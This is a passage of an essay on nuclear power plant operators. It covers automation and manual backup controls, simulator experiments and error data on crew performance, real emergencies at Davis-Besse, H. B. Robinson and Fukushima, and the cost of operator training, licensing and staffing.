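A hypothetical example shows why the stop controls need these restrictions. Suppose the emergency pumps fail to start automatically in one of every 10,000 accidents, and crews wrongly stop pumps that are working in one of every 1,000. Over 10,000 accidents, crews would rescue the plant by starting the pumps by hand at most once, and they would wrongly stop the pumps ten times. Manual control would then do more harm than good, unless stopping the pumps is sometimes necessary.

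Stopping the pumps is sometimes right, as in a tube rupture. Designers could automate this decision too, but the logic would need rules for every situation in which stopping is right, and mistakes in those rules could stop the pumps during a real leak.

Separate manual controls also add maintenance and testing, and designers have to decide what happens if manual and automatic commands conflict. The device that settles such conflicts can become a weak point shared by both. These are good reasons to keep the backup panel small and simple, as the NRC's policy does by limiting it to a few essential functions, but they are a weak argument for removing it. After a common-cause failure, an operator without a separate switch would have no quick way to start the equipment.

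## How well trained crews perform in experiments and emergencies

A crew may fail to take over when the automation breaks down, even if the plant has a good backup panel, clear procedures and a realistic simulator. Some psychologists expected this problem while the NRC was writing its new rules after Three Mile Island.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That usually includes watching the automatic equipment and taking over if it fails. Both jobs depend on abilities that people develop by running the plant themselves, which operators no longer do.

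An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Manual skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may handle it like a beginner. When they have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had built up before automation, which later generations would never acquire. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

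Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Reactor operators train on simulators. But she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general ways of solving problems rather than fixed responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least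 practice on the job.

Only a few experiments supported this argument, and most of them did not involve reactors. If the argument is right, crews should do well in the accidents they practise and much worse when a familiar accident stops developing the way it did in training.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

The best evidence comes from a research simulator in Halden, Norway, where fourteen crews of licensed operators from European pressurised water reactors each faced four simulated accidents in 2006. Two were steam generator tube ruptures and two were losses of feedwater, in which the steam generators run out of water and can no longer cool the reactor. One accident of each type was much like routine training, and the other had extra faults.

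Researchers from ten countries used the results in the International HRA Empirical Study. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability that people will fail at a task. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) lists how many crews missed the target for each task.

| Task | Failures, ordinary version | Failures, complicated version |
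|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the primary water quickly enough | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the primary pressure quickly enough | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency pumps | 0 of 14 | not counted |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve whose indicator reads "open" | not included | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve whose indicator reads "closed" | not included | 7 of 7 |
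| After losing feedwater, start backup cooling before the steam generators are dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start backup cooling within 25 minutes after they are dry | not needed | 0 of 7 |

Because of simulator problems, only ten crews had usable results for the loss of feedwater scenario. In the tube rupture scenario as a whole, crews failed 3 of 56 tasks in the ordinary version and 16 of 56 in the complicated one, although the two lists of tasks differ slightly.

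In the complicated tube rupture, a steam pipe and the tube broke at the same time, and crews lost the radiation readings that help identify the damaged steam generator. Half the crews did not isolate that generator in time. But crews did as well as before at cooling the reactor, a well-practised task that does not depend on the missing readings.

The most troubling result in the table concerns the relief valve, which stayed partly open after the crews had used it to lower the pressure. All seven crews whose indicator correctly read "open" closed the block valve behind the relief valve within the five minutes allowed, but none of the seven whose indicator wrongly read "closed" did. The crew at Three Mile Island had faced almost the same false reading 27 years earlier.

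The backup for a loss of feedwater is "feed and bleed", in which operators pump cold water into the primary loop and let hot water and steam out through the relief valves on the pressuriser. The procedure required them to start when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In the complicated version, two of the three level gauges stuck just above 12% while the steam generators emptied, so a crew that followed the instruction literally would never have started. Seven of the ten crews started late, but all seven did so within the next 25 minutes.

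Liao and colleagues saw operators follow procedures word for word even when this worked against a goal they understood, for example by waiting for conditions to worsen enough to meet the written criterion. They suggest that some operators do this under stress to save mental effort. Crews also skipped steps, misread them, or failed to keep checking the page of conditions that apply throughout a procedure. These slips were often easy to correct, but mistakes about what was happening in the plant had more serious consequences.

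All this fits Bainbridge's argument well, but the failure rates are a poor guide to how often crews would fail in their own plants. The researchers made the complicated versions unusually hard so that they could see differences between crews. Several time limits were stricter than those in a normal safety analysis, and some crews that missed a limit went on to control the accident. The simulator also had a computerised control room unlike the ones most of the crews worked in. The failure rates are still good evidence that a false reading can cause a trained crew to fail.

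### Four crews in the United States

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with four crews on the simulator of an American plant. One accident began with the loss of all feedwater. A single emergency pump appeared to be delivering full flow, but a valve in the wrong position was diverting the water, and the control room had no indicator for that valve. The false flow reading also kept the safety flowchart from turning red. All four crews still realised that no water was arriving and started feed and bleed in time.

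This is a better result than the one at Halden, and it shows that a false reading does not always mislead crews. The falling levels in the steam generators contradicted the flow reading, and the crews had 45 minutes to notice. But when feedwater came back, a tube broke in the first steam generator to receive it, and the incoming water masked the leak. Three of the four crews did not isolate that generator and control its pressure within the roughly 40 minutes available.

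All four crews failed in another accident. An electrical panel broke down, setting off many alarms and forcing the operators to control several systems by hand. After the reactor scrammed, the coolant pumps also lost the water that cools the seals around their shafts. Overheated seals can leak primary water, so the crews had to stop the coolant pumps and start a small standby pump before the seals reached 230°F, but they were busy with the effects of the panel failure. The same researchers also ran an ordinary tube rupture, and all three crews with usable results handled it.

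Four crews from one plant are a very small sample, but in both studies extra faults hurt crews' performance mainly by making the situation harder to understand, rather than by making the switches harder to operate.

### How well analysts predicted the failures

Before seeing the results, teams of specialists had estimated how likely crews were to fail at each task. Plants use such estimates to decide which accidents to prepare for with more equipment or training.

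The specialists usually ranked the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty, but their estimates of failure rates varied widely. For the Halden tube ruptures, estimates for the same task differed by a factor of about 30 to 100, even after the researchers dropped the highest and the lowest. A factor of 30 is the difference between one failure in 100 attempts and nearly one in three. The nine American teams' estimates differed by a factor of roughly 10 to 30 on most tasks. On the easy tube rupture, two unusual estimates widened the range to a factor of about 1,000.

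The teams were most consistently wrong about the hardest tasks, where many underestimated the chance of failure. No method reliably produced more cautious estimates than the others. Some methods gave nearly the same estimate for a task that every crew completed as for one that most crews failed.

All seven crews that missed the first deadline for feed and bleed recovered soon afterwards. Many teams had been too pessimistic, assuming that a crew that missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the second. Time and further evidence helped the crews, which supports giving operators a generous time margin instead of relying on a prompt response.

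The experiments are too small to give precise failure rates. When none of the 14 crews fails, an analyst can rule out only failure rates above roughly one in ten. Showing that crews fail once in a thousand attempts takes far more data, which only ordinary training can provide.

### Error counts from ordinary training

South Korean researchers have counted errors in recordings of crews training on simulators of their own plants. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, used 165 of these training sessions from 2017 to 2019, all from plants with fully digital control rooms. The sessions covered 20 scenarios, from a leaking drain valve to the loss of all feedwater.

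Operators made 27 errors in 22,792 attempts to read or check something, or about one in 840. They made 77 errors in 3,771 attempts to operate equipment or pass a request to other staff, or about one in 49. Among these actions, they made an error about once in 75 attempts at simple switching and about once in 19 attempts at continuous manual control, such as cooling the reactor by adjusting steam valves. Bainbridge expected automation to erode this kind of skill most. But continuous control is also harder in any plant than turning a switch, and the study had no comparison group that practised it every day.

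Crews in digital control rooms corrected only 10 of the 77 errors in operating equipment, compared with 9 of 20 in older rooms with analogue panels. That difference is probably too large to be chance, though the plants and scenarios were not identical. Park and colleagues suggest that operators in digital rooms have the extra work of navigating screens. It may also be harder to notice a colleague's mistake at a separate workstation than at a large panel that everyone can see. But crews in digital rooms corrected a larger share of mistakes in reading and checking, 15 of 27 compared with 6 of 17.

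The United States has a different system, SACADA, in which a plant's own instructors record how crews perform. The NRC started it after finding that reports on real accidents yielded data slowly. An earlier project had analysed only about 20 events by 2011, and such reports rarely include how many crews did the same task successfully. *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database* (Azarm, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses 25,784 graded performances of 2,014 training tasks.

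Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, used both countries' data to estimate how often a crew would fail to start feed and bleed. One American analysis divided the job into three parts and looked for similar tasks in the database:

- Crews failed to notice the need for action in 2 of 155 cases, or 1.3%.
- They made the wrong decision in 4 of 1,169 cases, or 0.3%.
- They failed to carry out the action in 1 of 420 cases, or 0.2%.

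A crew succeeds only if it gets all three parts right, so the chance of failure is 1 − (0.9871 × 0.9966 × 0.9976), or about 1.9%. Two other analyses of the American data gave 3.9% and 6.1%. The Korean data gave 7.8%, which the analysts halved to 3.9% because they assumed a later step in the procedure would catch half of the mistakes.

A failure rate of 2% to 6% is plausible for an ordinary loss of feedwater and consistent with the ten successful crews at Halden. It would be far too low for the version with stuck gauges, in which seven of the ten crews started too late. Whether the real accident resembles the training matters more than the average failure rate.

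Neither database covers large earthquakes or control room fires, because crews seldom train for them. According to the NRC, the American plants take part voluntarily, so those that contribute may not be typical. Chang and Franklin (2018), in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, add that analysts need to adjust simulator results before applying them to real accidents, because stress, crew makeup and the definition of success can differ.

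*Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined 190 reports from Chinese plants between 2007 and 2020. About 53% involved an active error, a mistake with an immediate effect, but 92% involved a latent error, an existing weakness such as poor supervision or planning. Even a perfectly trained control room crew would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

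### Skill decay and levels of automation

Direct measurements of how quickly reactor operators lose their skills are hard to find. *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) notes that researchers had not studied the problem systematically in automated process plants. The first of its two experiments compared kinds of refresher training for 68 people who had learned a start-up procedure on a simulated plant. The comparison is useful for designing courses, but the participants were not licensed reactor crews.

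Other researchers varied the gap between training sessions on computerised emergency procedures from one week to four. More frequent training made people faster but did not always reduce their errors. The obvious experiment is to leave licensed crews without practice for six months or a year and then test them, but requalification rules prevent plants from doing this with operators who are going back on shift. The interval between training weeks is therefore based mostly on experience and convenience rather than a measured rate of forgetting.

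According to a common theory called the "lumberjack" model, more automation helps people in normal conditions but hurts them more when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures on a full-scope nuclear simulator, and did not find the predicted trade-off. Christopher Wickens and other supporters of the model replied that the experiment did not properly test what happens when automation fails.

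That objection is reasonable, but the result still matters because much of the support for the model comes from simpler laboratory tasks, while real crews have colleagues, alarms and procedures to help them notice a failure. Bainbridge's argument may also hold for operators who go years without practice, even if a short experiment with already skilled operators does not show it.

Park and colleagues found a hint that experience protects people from errors on automated tasks. Thirty-six Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students used a simplified simulator in which some start-up tasks had automatic rod control. The researchers estimated that students made about four times as many errors on the automated tasks as on the others, although the statistical evidence was weak. For licensed operators the estimate was 1.7 times, a difference small enough to be chance. Many students started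 the automatic control, stopped watching the core temperature and lost track of the plant, even though they had less to do by hand.

Designers can help operators by showing them what automatic equipment is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three experiments with licensed crews. This information helped in the first two, where the automation controlled individual components. The third found no similar benefit when the automation ran whole procedures.

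This leaves little direct evidence about how crews would perform in new reactor designs. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), NRC staff members Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues expect these plants to be highly automated and their operators to need new kinds of information to follow what is happening. The experiments with existing crews are only a partial guide to plants where automation handles most tasks from start-up to shutdown.

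### Davis-Besse, 1985

Unlike experiments, real emergencies involve surprise, danger and equipment that breaks in ways nobody planned. On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the site of the 1977 warning incident, lost all the water supply to its steam generators.

At about 1:35 a.m., with the reactor at 90% power, one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically half a minute later. A false signal then closed the valves that supplied steam to the other main pump. As the water in the steam generators fell, an automatic system was about to start the emergency feedwater. An operator tried to start it manually first, but he pressed the wrong pair of buttons. This signaled to the system that both steam generators had a broken steam pipe, so it shut off the water to both.

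The crew noticed the mistake within about a minute and reset the system. But the two valves that had closed would not reopen, and both emergency pumps had stopped because their turbines ran too fast, which left the plant with no feedwater.

Staff left the control room to restore the water supply to the steam generators by hand. Unlicensed equipment operators opened the stuck valves by turning the handwheels and worked to restart the emergency pumps, but they had trouble resetting the pumps and needed help from a more experienced colleague. A supervisor went to a separate start-up pump that the plant had deliberately disabled, put its fuses back and opened its valves. Water reached the steam generators again after about 12 minutes. During that time the relief valve on the pressuriser also failed to close properly, and an operator closed the block valve behind it. The core was not damaged.

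The crew made the original fault worse and then rescued the plant. The automatic system would have given the correct command if the operator had waited a few seconds. But the emergency pumps might well have failed anyway, and no automatic equipment could have replaced the fuses or turned the handwheels.

The training was a mixed success. Operators knew about stuck relief valves by then, and the lessons of 1979 are probably why they used the block valve quickly. But Davis-Besse did not yet have a simulator of its own control room, where the operator could have practised with those buttons. The buttons were also badly arranged, so better labels might have helped as much as more training.

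The supervisor made another debatable choice when he delayed feed and bleed. The procedure called for it once both steam generators were effectively dry, but he expected feedwater to return soon. Feed and bleed would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and led to a long clean-up. He was right about the feedwater, but the delay could have been dangerous if the repairs had taken much longer, so the successful result is weak evidence that he made a good decision.

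### H. B. Robinson, 2010

By 2010, every American plant had its own simulator and a mature requalification programme. On March 28 that year, an electrical cable failed at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina and started a fire. A breaker that should have disconnected the cable did not open. The electrical disturbance slowed one of the coolant pumps, and the protection system shut down the reactor.

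The shutdown worked, but the loss of power to some equipment left steam escaping through drain lines. This cooled the primary water too quickly and lowered its pressure until the emergency pumps started automatically. A valve also closed and cut off one source of cooling for the coolant pump seals, which the crew did not notice for more than half an hour. About four hours after the first fire, the operators reset an electrical relay without first making sure the damaged circuit was isolated. Power flowed back into the fault and started a second fire.

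The seals held and the core was not damaged, but experienced, requalified operators had missed important changes and made the electrical fault worse. NRC inspectors found weaknesses in how the crew used its procedures and how its supervisors kept track of the plant as a whole. They also found that the company had not properly based its operator training on what the job required, a finding the agency rated White.

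This case happened long after the reforms, so it is hard to dismiss as a failure of the old system. It also closely resembles the American simulator experiment in which all four crews failed. In both, an electrical fault created so much work that operators overlooked the cooling of the pump seals. The resemblance is some evidence that the experiments capture a real weakness.

The training may still have helped. The crew kept the core cool through two fires and several equipment failures, though nobody can tell how an untrained crew would have done. Automatic equipment did much of this in the first minutes, while the crew had the longer job of bringing the plant to a stable condition.

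### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had an unusual cooling system, called "isolation condensers", that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes inside two tanks of water, condensed, and flowed back by gravity. Operators could control the system by opening and closing valves.

After the earthquake on March 11, 2011, the reactor scrammed and both condensers started automatically. Operators turned them off about ten minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than its written limit of 55°C an hour. They then followed normal practice and switched one condenser on and off to control the pressure. That condenser was off when the tsunami cut the plant's power at about 3:37 p.m.

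The loss of battery power left the control room dark. The condensers had a safety feature that sent a command to close their valves if a pipe broke, and the loss of power to its detectors produced the same command. Operators could not see the positions of the valves, and managers in the plant's emergency centre went on believing for hours that the condensers were working.

Some indicator lamps came back at about 6:18 p.m. and showed that valves were closed. Operators opened them and saw some steam outside. A few minutes later they closed one again because they feared the tank might be running out of water. They reopened it at about 9:30 p.m., but by then the core had probably suffered severe damage.

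The Japanese government's investigation committee found that nobody on the shift had actually operated the condensers before that day. Some of what the operators knew about how a working condenser looked and sounded came from older colleagues, who described a roar and large clouds of steam. The committee criticised the company for not giving its staff a better understanding of the equipment. By contrast, the Dresden plant in Illinois must periodically test how well its similar condenser removes heat.

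Better training would probably have made people suspect sooner that the condensers had stopped, but it is much less certain that it would have saved the reactor. Some of the valves were inside the containment building, where nobody could reach them, and investigators could not establish exactly how far those valves had closed. The crew also had to work without working instruments, in little light and through continuing aftershocks. Training was only one of the plant's weaknesses, since its owner had not protected it against a tsunami of that size.

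Other crews did better with more surviving equipment. At Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring plant that kept one connection to the grid, workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restore cooling to its reactors. In August 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the North Anna plant in Virginia and scrammed both reactors. One of the four emergency generators then failed, and the staff brought a spare into service. Such successes receive far less attention than failures, so the three emergencies above are good evidence of how takeovers can go wrong but not of how often they do.

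### Can training take the credit for safer plants?

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. A typical reactor scrammed unexpectedly several times a year in the early 1980s and now does so less than once a year. The plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible electricity in 1980 and have produced around 90% or more in most years since the early 2000s. Serious equipment failures and other significant events have also become rarer.

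Operators also get far more training than they did then. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*, they now routinely spend every sixth week in classrooms or simulators. It is tempting to put the two trends together, but several other things improved at the same time:

- Owners replaced unreliable equipment and improved maintenance, which directly reduces the number of scrams.
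- Plants redesigned their control rooms. HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, credits investigations after Three Mile Island with significant improvements.
- The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the NRC spread the lessons of accidents and near-misses from one plant to another.
- Companies gained experience with their reactors, and some of the weaker plants closed.

No American power reactor ran without the licensing and requalification rules, so researchers can't compare plants that had them with plants that didn't. As a partial substitute, they could compare plants whose owners bought simulators early with plants whose owners waited until the 1987 rule required them. The results would still be hard to interpret, because owners who bought simulators early probably also spent more on maintenance.

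In any case, the indicators mostly don't measure how well crews can handle an emergency. A low number of scrams shows only that the plant seldom gets into trouble. Crews' results on unfamiliar scenarios from year to year would be a better measure, and the training databases could eventually supply them if more plants took part.

There is still a good case that training helps, because crews in the experiments handled familiar accidents well and untrained people probably could not have. The evidence is much weaker on how much training is enough and how well it prepares operators for faults outside the usual scenarios.

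Greater reliability also recreates the problem Bainbridge described. Suppose a reactor has six crews and scrams six times a year, so each crew handles about one scram a year. If better equipment reduces the number to one scram every two years, each crew will average one every 12 years, and many operators will have to learn almost everything they know about emergencies from the simulator.

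## What licensing, training and staffing cost

Keeping licensed crews on duty and trained costs the American nuclear industry roughly $1.2 billion a year, or about $1.55 per megawatt-hour of electricity. That is about 5% of the cost of generating the electricity. Nearly half the money pays people for ordinary work, and most of the rest goes to training. The federal licensing process accounts for about eight cents of the $1.55.

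The costs in this section are rough estimates. Utilities do not publish operator costs separately, so anyone who wants a total has to add it up from wages, staffing numbers and a few contracts, and guess some of the parts.

### Six people for one seat

An operator position staffed around the clock needs 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours, but a reactor operator spends far fewer on shift. Operators at Southern Nuclear (2021), which runs plants in Georgia and Alabama, train for one week after every five weeks of work, or about 347 hours a year. Assuming holidays and sickness take another 233 hours, or just under six weeks, that leaves 1,500 hours on shift.

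Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. At 1,500 hours per person, that requires 5.84 people, or about six. Without the training weeks it would require 4.7, so regular training adds about one person per seat.

A site with one running reactor must have four licensed people on each shift, which takes about 23 employees to cover. The actual average is about 38 licensed operators per reactor. Even if each of the 94 reactors needed four licensed people per shift of its own, the legal minimum would account for only about 2,200 of the country's 3,600 active operators. The rest provide spare cover or work as managers and instructors who keep their licences. Existing plants would not necessarily shrink their crews if the NRC lowered the minimum, because most already employ well over the current one.

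### What the operators are paid

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* gives the median pay of a nuclear reactor operator as $122,890 in May 2025. According to the Bureau, utility employers also pay $29.24 for insurance, pensions, paid leave and payroll taxes for every $48.42 of wages, or about 60% on top of wages. If nuclear plants are typical of utilities, an operator costs about $197,000 a year and a continuously staffed seat about $1.15 million.

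Pay and benefits for 3,600 operators total about $710 million a year. American reactors generated 784.8 million megawatt-hours in 2025, according to *Update on the Industry* (Neill, 2026), a presentation for the industry's trade association. Operators therefore cost about 90 cents per megawatt-hour in pay and benefits.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025) puts the average total generating cost at $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023. Operating costs made up $19.38 of this, and fuel and capital spending made up the rest. Operators' pay is a little under 3% of the total generating cost. It is about 7% of the industry's labour bill of nearly $10.5 billion, since a plant employs many more people in maintenance, security and engineering than in the control room.

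The estimate could be too low. Senior operators probably earn more than the median, and the Bureau counts 5,200 reactor operator jobs, well above the NRC's number of active licences. That figure may include trainees and unlicensed staff, but using it would raise the cost to $1.31 per megawatt-hour.

### Training a new operator

A plant pays its candidates throughout the licensing course and has to find other people to do their old jobs. Many candidates come from jobs like nuclear technician, where median pay is $110,240 a year, or about $177,000 with benefits. Eighteen months at that rate costs about $265,000 per person.

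Some candidates drop out. If a class of 12 loses three people halfway through and the other nine get their licences, the plant pays for 15.75 years of work, or $2.8 million, which is about $310,000 for each new operator. About 420 people a year passed the licensing examination between 2007 and 2022, so at that rate the industry would spend about $130 million a year on trainees' pay. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because some of the 420 were operators moving up to a senior licence, who already knew much of the material.

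The cost of a new operator depends heavily on the length of the course. Initial licence courses at Duke Energy's six nuclear stations used to take 15 to 24 months. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training* (2023) describes how Duke replaced them with a standard 12-month programme for classes of 12, partly to cut costs and partly because some stations struggled to replace operators who left. Duke aimed for every candidate to pass the NRC examination. In the example above, a 12-month course would lower the cost of each new operator to about $206,000.

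### Instructors and simulators

The number of instructors is uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), working with Xcel Energy, estimated that newer training technology could save about $3.4 million a year and eliminate 16 to 24 posts, including seven to nine in operations training. An operations training department must therefore have more staff than that. Assuming 15 people for each of the 63 power-plant training programmes, paid the same as operators, instruction costs about $186 million a year. This counts a few people twice because some instructors are also licensed operators.

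Prices for complete simulators are seldom public, but prices for some upgrades are. CAE (2003), a simulator manufacturer, won a C$6 million contract to modernise the simulator at Romania's Cernavoda plant with new computers, new instructor stations and many new models of plant systems. The NRC capped a contract for work on one of its own training simulators at $2.94 million. The work covered moving the software to new computers and replacing the model of the containment building.

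A reasonable guess is that a new full-scope simulator costs $20 million and lasts 20 years, and that engineers, repairs and software add $1 million a year. Each simulator would then cost $2 million a year before interest, and 63 of them would cost $126 million a year.

Changing the real control room costs more because the simulator, procedures and training must change with it. In 2023 an American utility agreed to pay up to $15 million just to update the procedures and training for new control rooms at two reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *GSE to assist in US control room upgrade project* (2023). This added cost is a disadvantage of strict simulator rules because it makes owners slower to replace old equipment.

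### Paperwork and the NRC's own work

The NRC estimates that Part 55 takes 171,299 hours of reporting and record-keeping a year and costs $54.3 million. The estimate covers 94 organisations, of which 63 are power-plant training programmes and 31 are research and test reactors or other non-power sites.

About half of the hours counted as paperwork go to writing initial examinations. Plants write about 39 of these a year and spend around 2,250 hours on each, or about 88,000 hours in all. Copying the examinations and storing the records costs less than $10,000 nationwide.

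The $54.3 million probably overstates what plants spend. The NRC priced every hour at $317, the rate it charges for its own professional staff. At an operator's cost of about $95 an hour, the same work would come to about $16 million. The $54.3 million also overlaps with the instructors' salaries already counted.

The NRC spends 28,827 hours a year on this work, time it values at $9.1 million. The agency has to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, so reactor owners pay most of this cost too.

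### Operators, training and licensing

The table puts the parts together, using the NRC's higher figure for paperwork.

| Part | Million dollars a year | Dollars per megawatt-hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' pay outside training | 591 | 0.75 | 3,600 people at $197,000 |
| Operators' pay during training | 118 | 0.15 | One week in six |
| Trainees' pay | 130 | 0.17 | 18 months; a quarter drop out (assumed) |
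| Instructors | 186 | 0.24 | 15 per programme (assumed) |
| Simulators | 126 | 0.16 | $2 million each a year (assumed) |
| Part 55 paperwork | 54 | 0.07 | NRC estimate |
| NRC's own work | 9 | 0.01 | NRC estimate |
| **Total** | **1,214** | **1.55** | |

The first row is the cost of having operators at all. An owner would pay most of it even without federal rules, because somebody has to start the plant, adjust it and direct the maintenance.

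Training and simulators cost another $560 million, or 71 cents per megawatt-hour. It is debatable how much of this spending is due to the rules. Any sensible owner would train its operators anyway, and France trains its operators at length without government licences. But before the Three Mile Island accident, Metropolitan Edison gave its operators only about a week of simulator training a year. Without the rules, some owners would probably spend much less than they do now.

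The last two rows come closest to the cost of licensing itself. They total $63 million, or eight cents per megawatt-hour, which is about a quarter of 1% of the generating cost.

Errors in the assumptions would not change the estimate much. If everyone earned 50% more and simulators cost twice as much, the total would be $2.36 per megawatt-hour, or about 7% of the generating cost. The share of the full cost of owning a plant is lower, because the Nuclear Energy Institute's figure for generating cost leaves out property taxes, interest, depreciation, spent fuel storage and profit.

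### How many accidents would it have to prevent?

Training and licensing together cost about $620 million a year, or $6.6 million per reactor. They pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly probability of an accident by at least that cost divided by the loss from one accident.

The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion at 1980s prices. A similar accident today could plausibly cost $10 billion, including inflation, the value of the destroyed reactor and the cost of replacing its electricity, though this figure is an assumption. In December 2023 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant after the Fukushima Daiichi accident would cost ¥23.4 trillion, about $160 billion at the time. In most core-melt accidents, the radioactive material would probably stay inside the containment building. If one in ten accidents were as costly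 as Fukushima and the rest cost $10 billion each, the average loss would be $25 billion.

| Spending to be repaid | If an accident costs $10 billion | If it costs $25 billion | If it costs $160 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training and licensing ($6.6 million per reactor) | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Licensing alone ($0.67 million per reactor) | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 240,000 |

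Each entry is a reduction in one reactor's annual chance of an accident. In the middle column, training and licensing together break even if they prevent one core melt every 40 years across the 94 reactors. Licensing alone has to prevent one about every 390 years.

The 40-year figure is demanding. Risk studies of American plants typically put the chance of core damage between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor each year. If the true chance is one in 50,000, it would have to be about 14 times as high without this training for the spending to break even. That could be so, because the risk studies assume trained crews. In the simulator data, trained crews failed to start feed and bleed only about 2% to 6% of the time, and untrained people would surely fail far more often. But crews cannot prevent every kind of accident, so a factor of 14 is not a safe assumption.

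American power reactors had one core melt in roughly their first 500 reactor-years and none in about 4,500 since. That is a large improvement, but a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain, and equipment improved over the same period, so the record is little help in judging how much licensing, training and staffing contributed.

Licensing alone is much easier to justify. If the accident risk with licensing is one in 50,000 and the average loss is $25 billion, licensing breaks even if the risk without it would be about one in 21,000. If every accident were as bad as Fukushima, the break-even risk without licensing would be about one in 41,000. Nobody has measured whether licensing reduces risk that much. It might do so by forcing weak training departments to improve, since examiners from outside the company see their candidates fail.

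Good crews prevent shutdowns as well as accidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1 million of sales for each day it is shut down, assuming electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. Avoiding seven days of shutdown a year would cover the whole cost of training and licensing. Owners therefore have a commercial reason to train people well for ordinary operation, but much less reason to prepare them for rare accidents. Compulsory insurance and the industry fund together cover about $16 billion, a tenth of what the Fukushima accident cost, and federal law limits owners' liability beyond that. Much of the benefit of preventing the worst accidents therefore goes to people outside the company, which is a good argument for making the training compulsory.

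### Duke Energy's complaint

The industry's objections to Part 55 are often about particular forms and duplicate checks rather than training itself. When the NRC asked for comments on its burden estimate in September 2025, Duke Energy was the company that answered. It argued that some of the information the NRC collects is unnecessary because inspectors already review, every two years, how plants maintain their operators' licences.

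Duke proposed that the NRC renew licences as part of that inspection, instead of requiring a separate application for each operator every six years. It also wanted to drop the signatures on the application form, which sometimes required passing paper copies around the plant. Finally, it asked for an "other" category on the form for cases such as an operator missing a requalification test.

The NRC agreed that its inspections cover operators' test performance and the conditions on their licences, but said it could not adopt the proposal without changing its regulations, which require an application for each renewal. It promised to consider the idea in a rule it was preparing to remove outdated or redundant requirements, under a May 2025 executive order on reforming the agency. The NRC kept the signatures, citing its regulations and the Atomic Energy Act, although it already accepts electronic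 ones in some systems and plans web-based forms. It rejected the "other" category because the form is only for licence applications, and plants should report a missed test to the regional office.

Duke has a good case on renewals. The NRC explained why it could not change the form immediately, but gave no safety reason for keeping a separate application. However, the saving would be small. With 3,600 operators and six-year licences, about 600 renewals fall due each year. Assuming each takes eight hours, abolishing the separate application would save about $1.5 million a year even at the NRC's hourly rate, or a fifth of a cent per megawatt-hour.

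Shortening the training course would save far more. If every plant cut its course from 18 months to 12, as Duke did without waiting for a new rule, the industry would save about $43 million a year in trainees' pay. The saving is worthwhile only if the graduates are as good as those from the longer course, which a high pass rate would not prove.

The licensing system has not stopped large plants from cutting their overall costs. Their operating costs, adjusted for inflation, fell by a third between 2012 and 2023, from $28.93 to $19.38 per megawatt-hour, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. That drop of $9.55 is about 12 times the estimated total cost of training and licensing.

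### Small reactors

The objection is much stronger for small reactors. A crew of four costs about the same whatever the reactor's size, so the cost per megawatt-hour rises as output falls. The figures in the table are based on the minimum crew for a single reactor, which costs about $4.6 million a year, and on each reactor producing 92.7% of its maximum output, the average for American plants in 2025.

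| Reactor's electrical output | Cost of the minimum crew per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | $0.57 |
| 300 megawatts | $1.89 |
| 50 megawatts | $11 |
| 5 megawatts | $113 |

Existing plants already benefit from sharing staff and equipment. Two reactors with a common control room need only one more licensed person on shift than a single reactor does. This is one of many reasons operating costs averaged $18.03 per megawatt-hour at sites with several reactors and $25.40 at sites with one.

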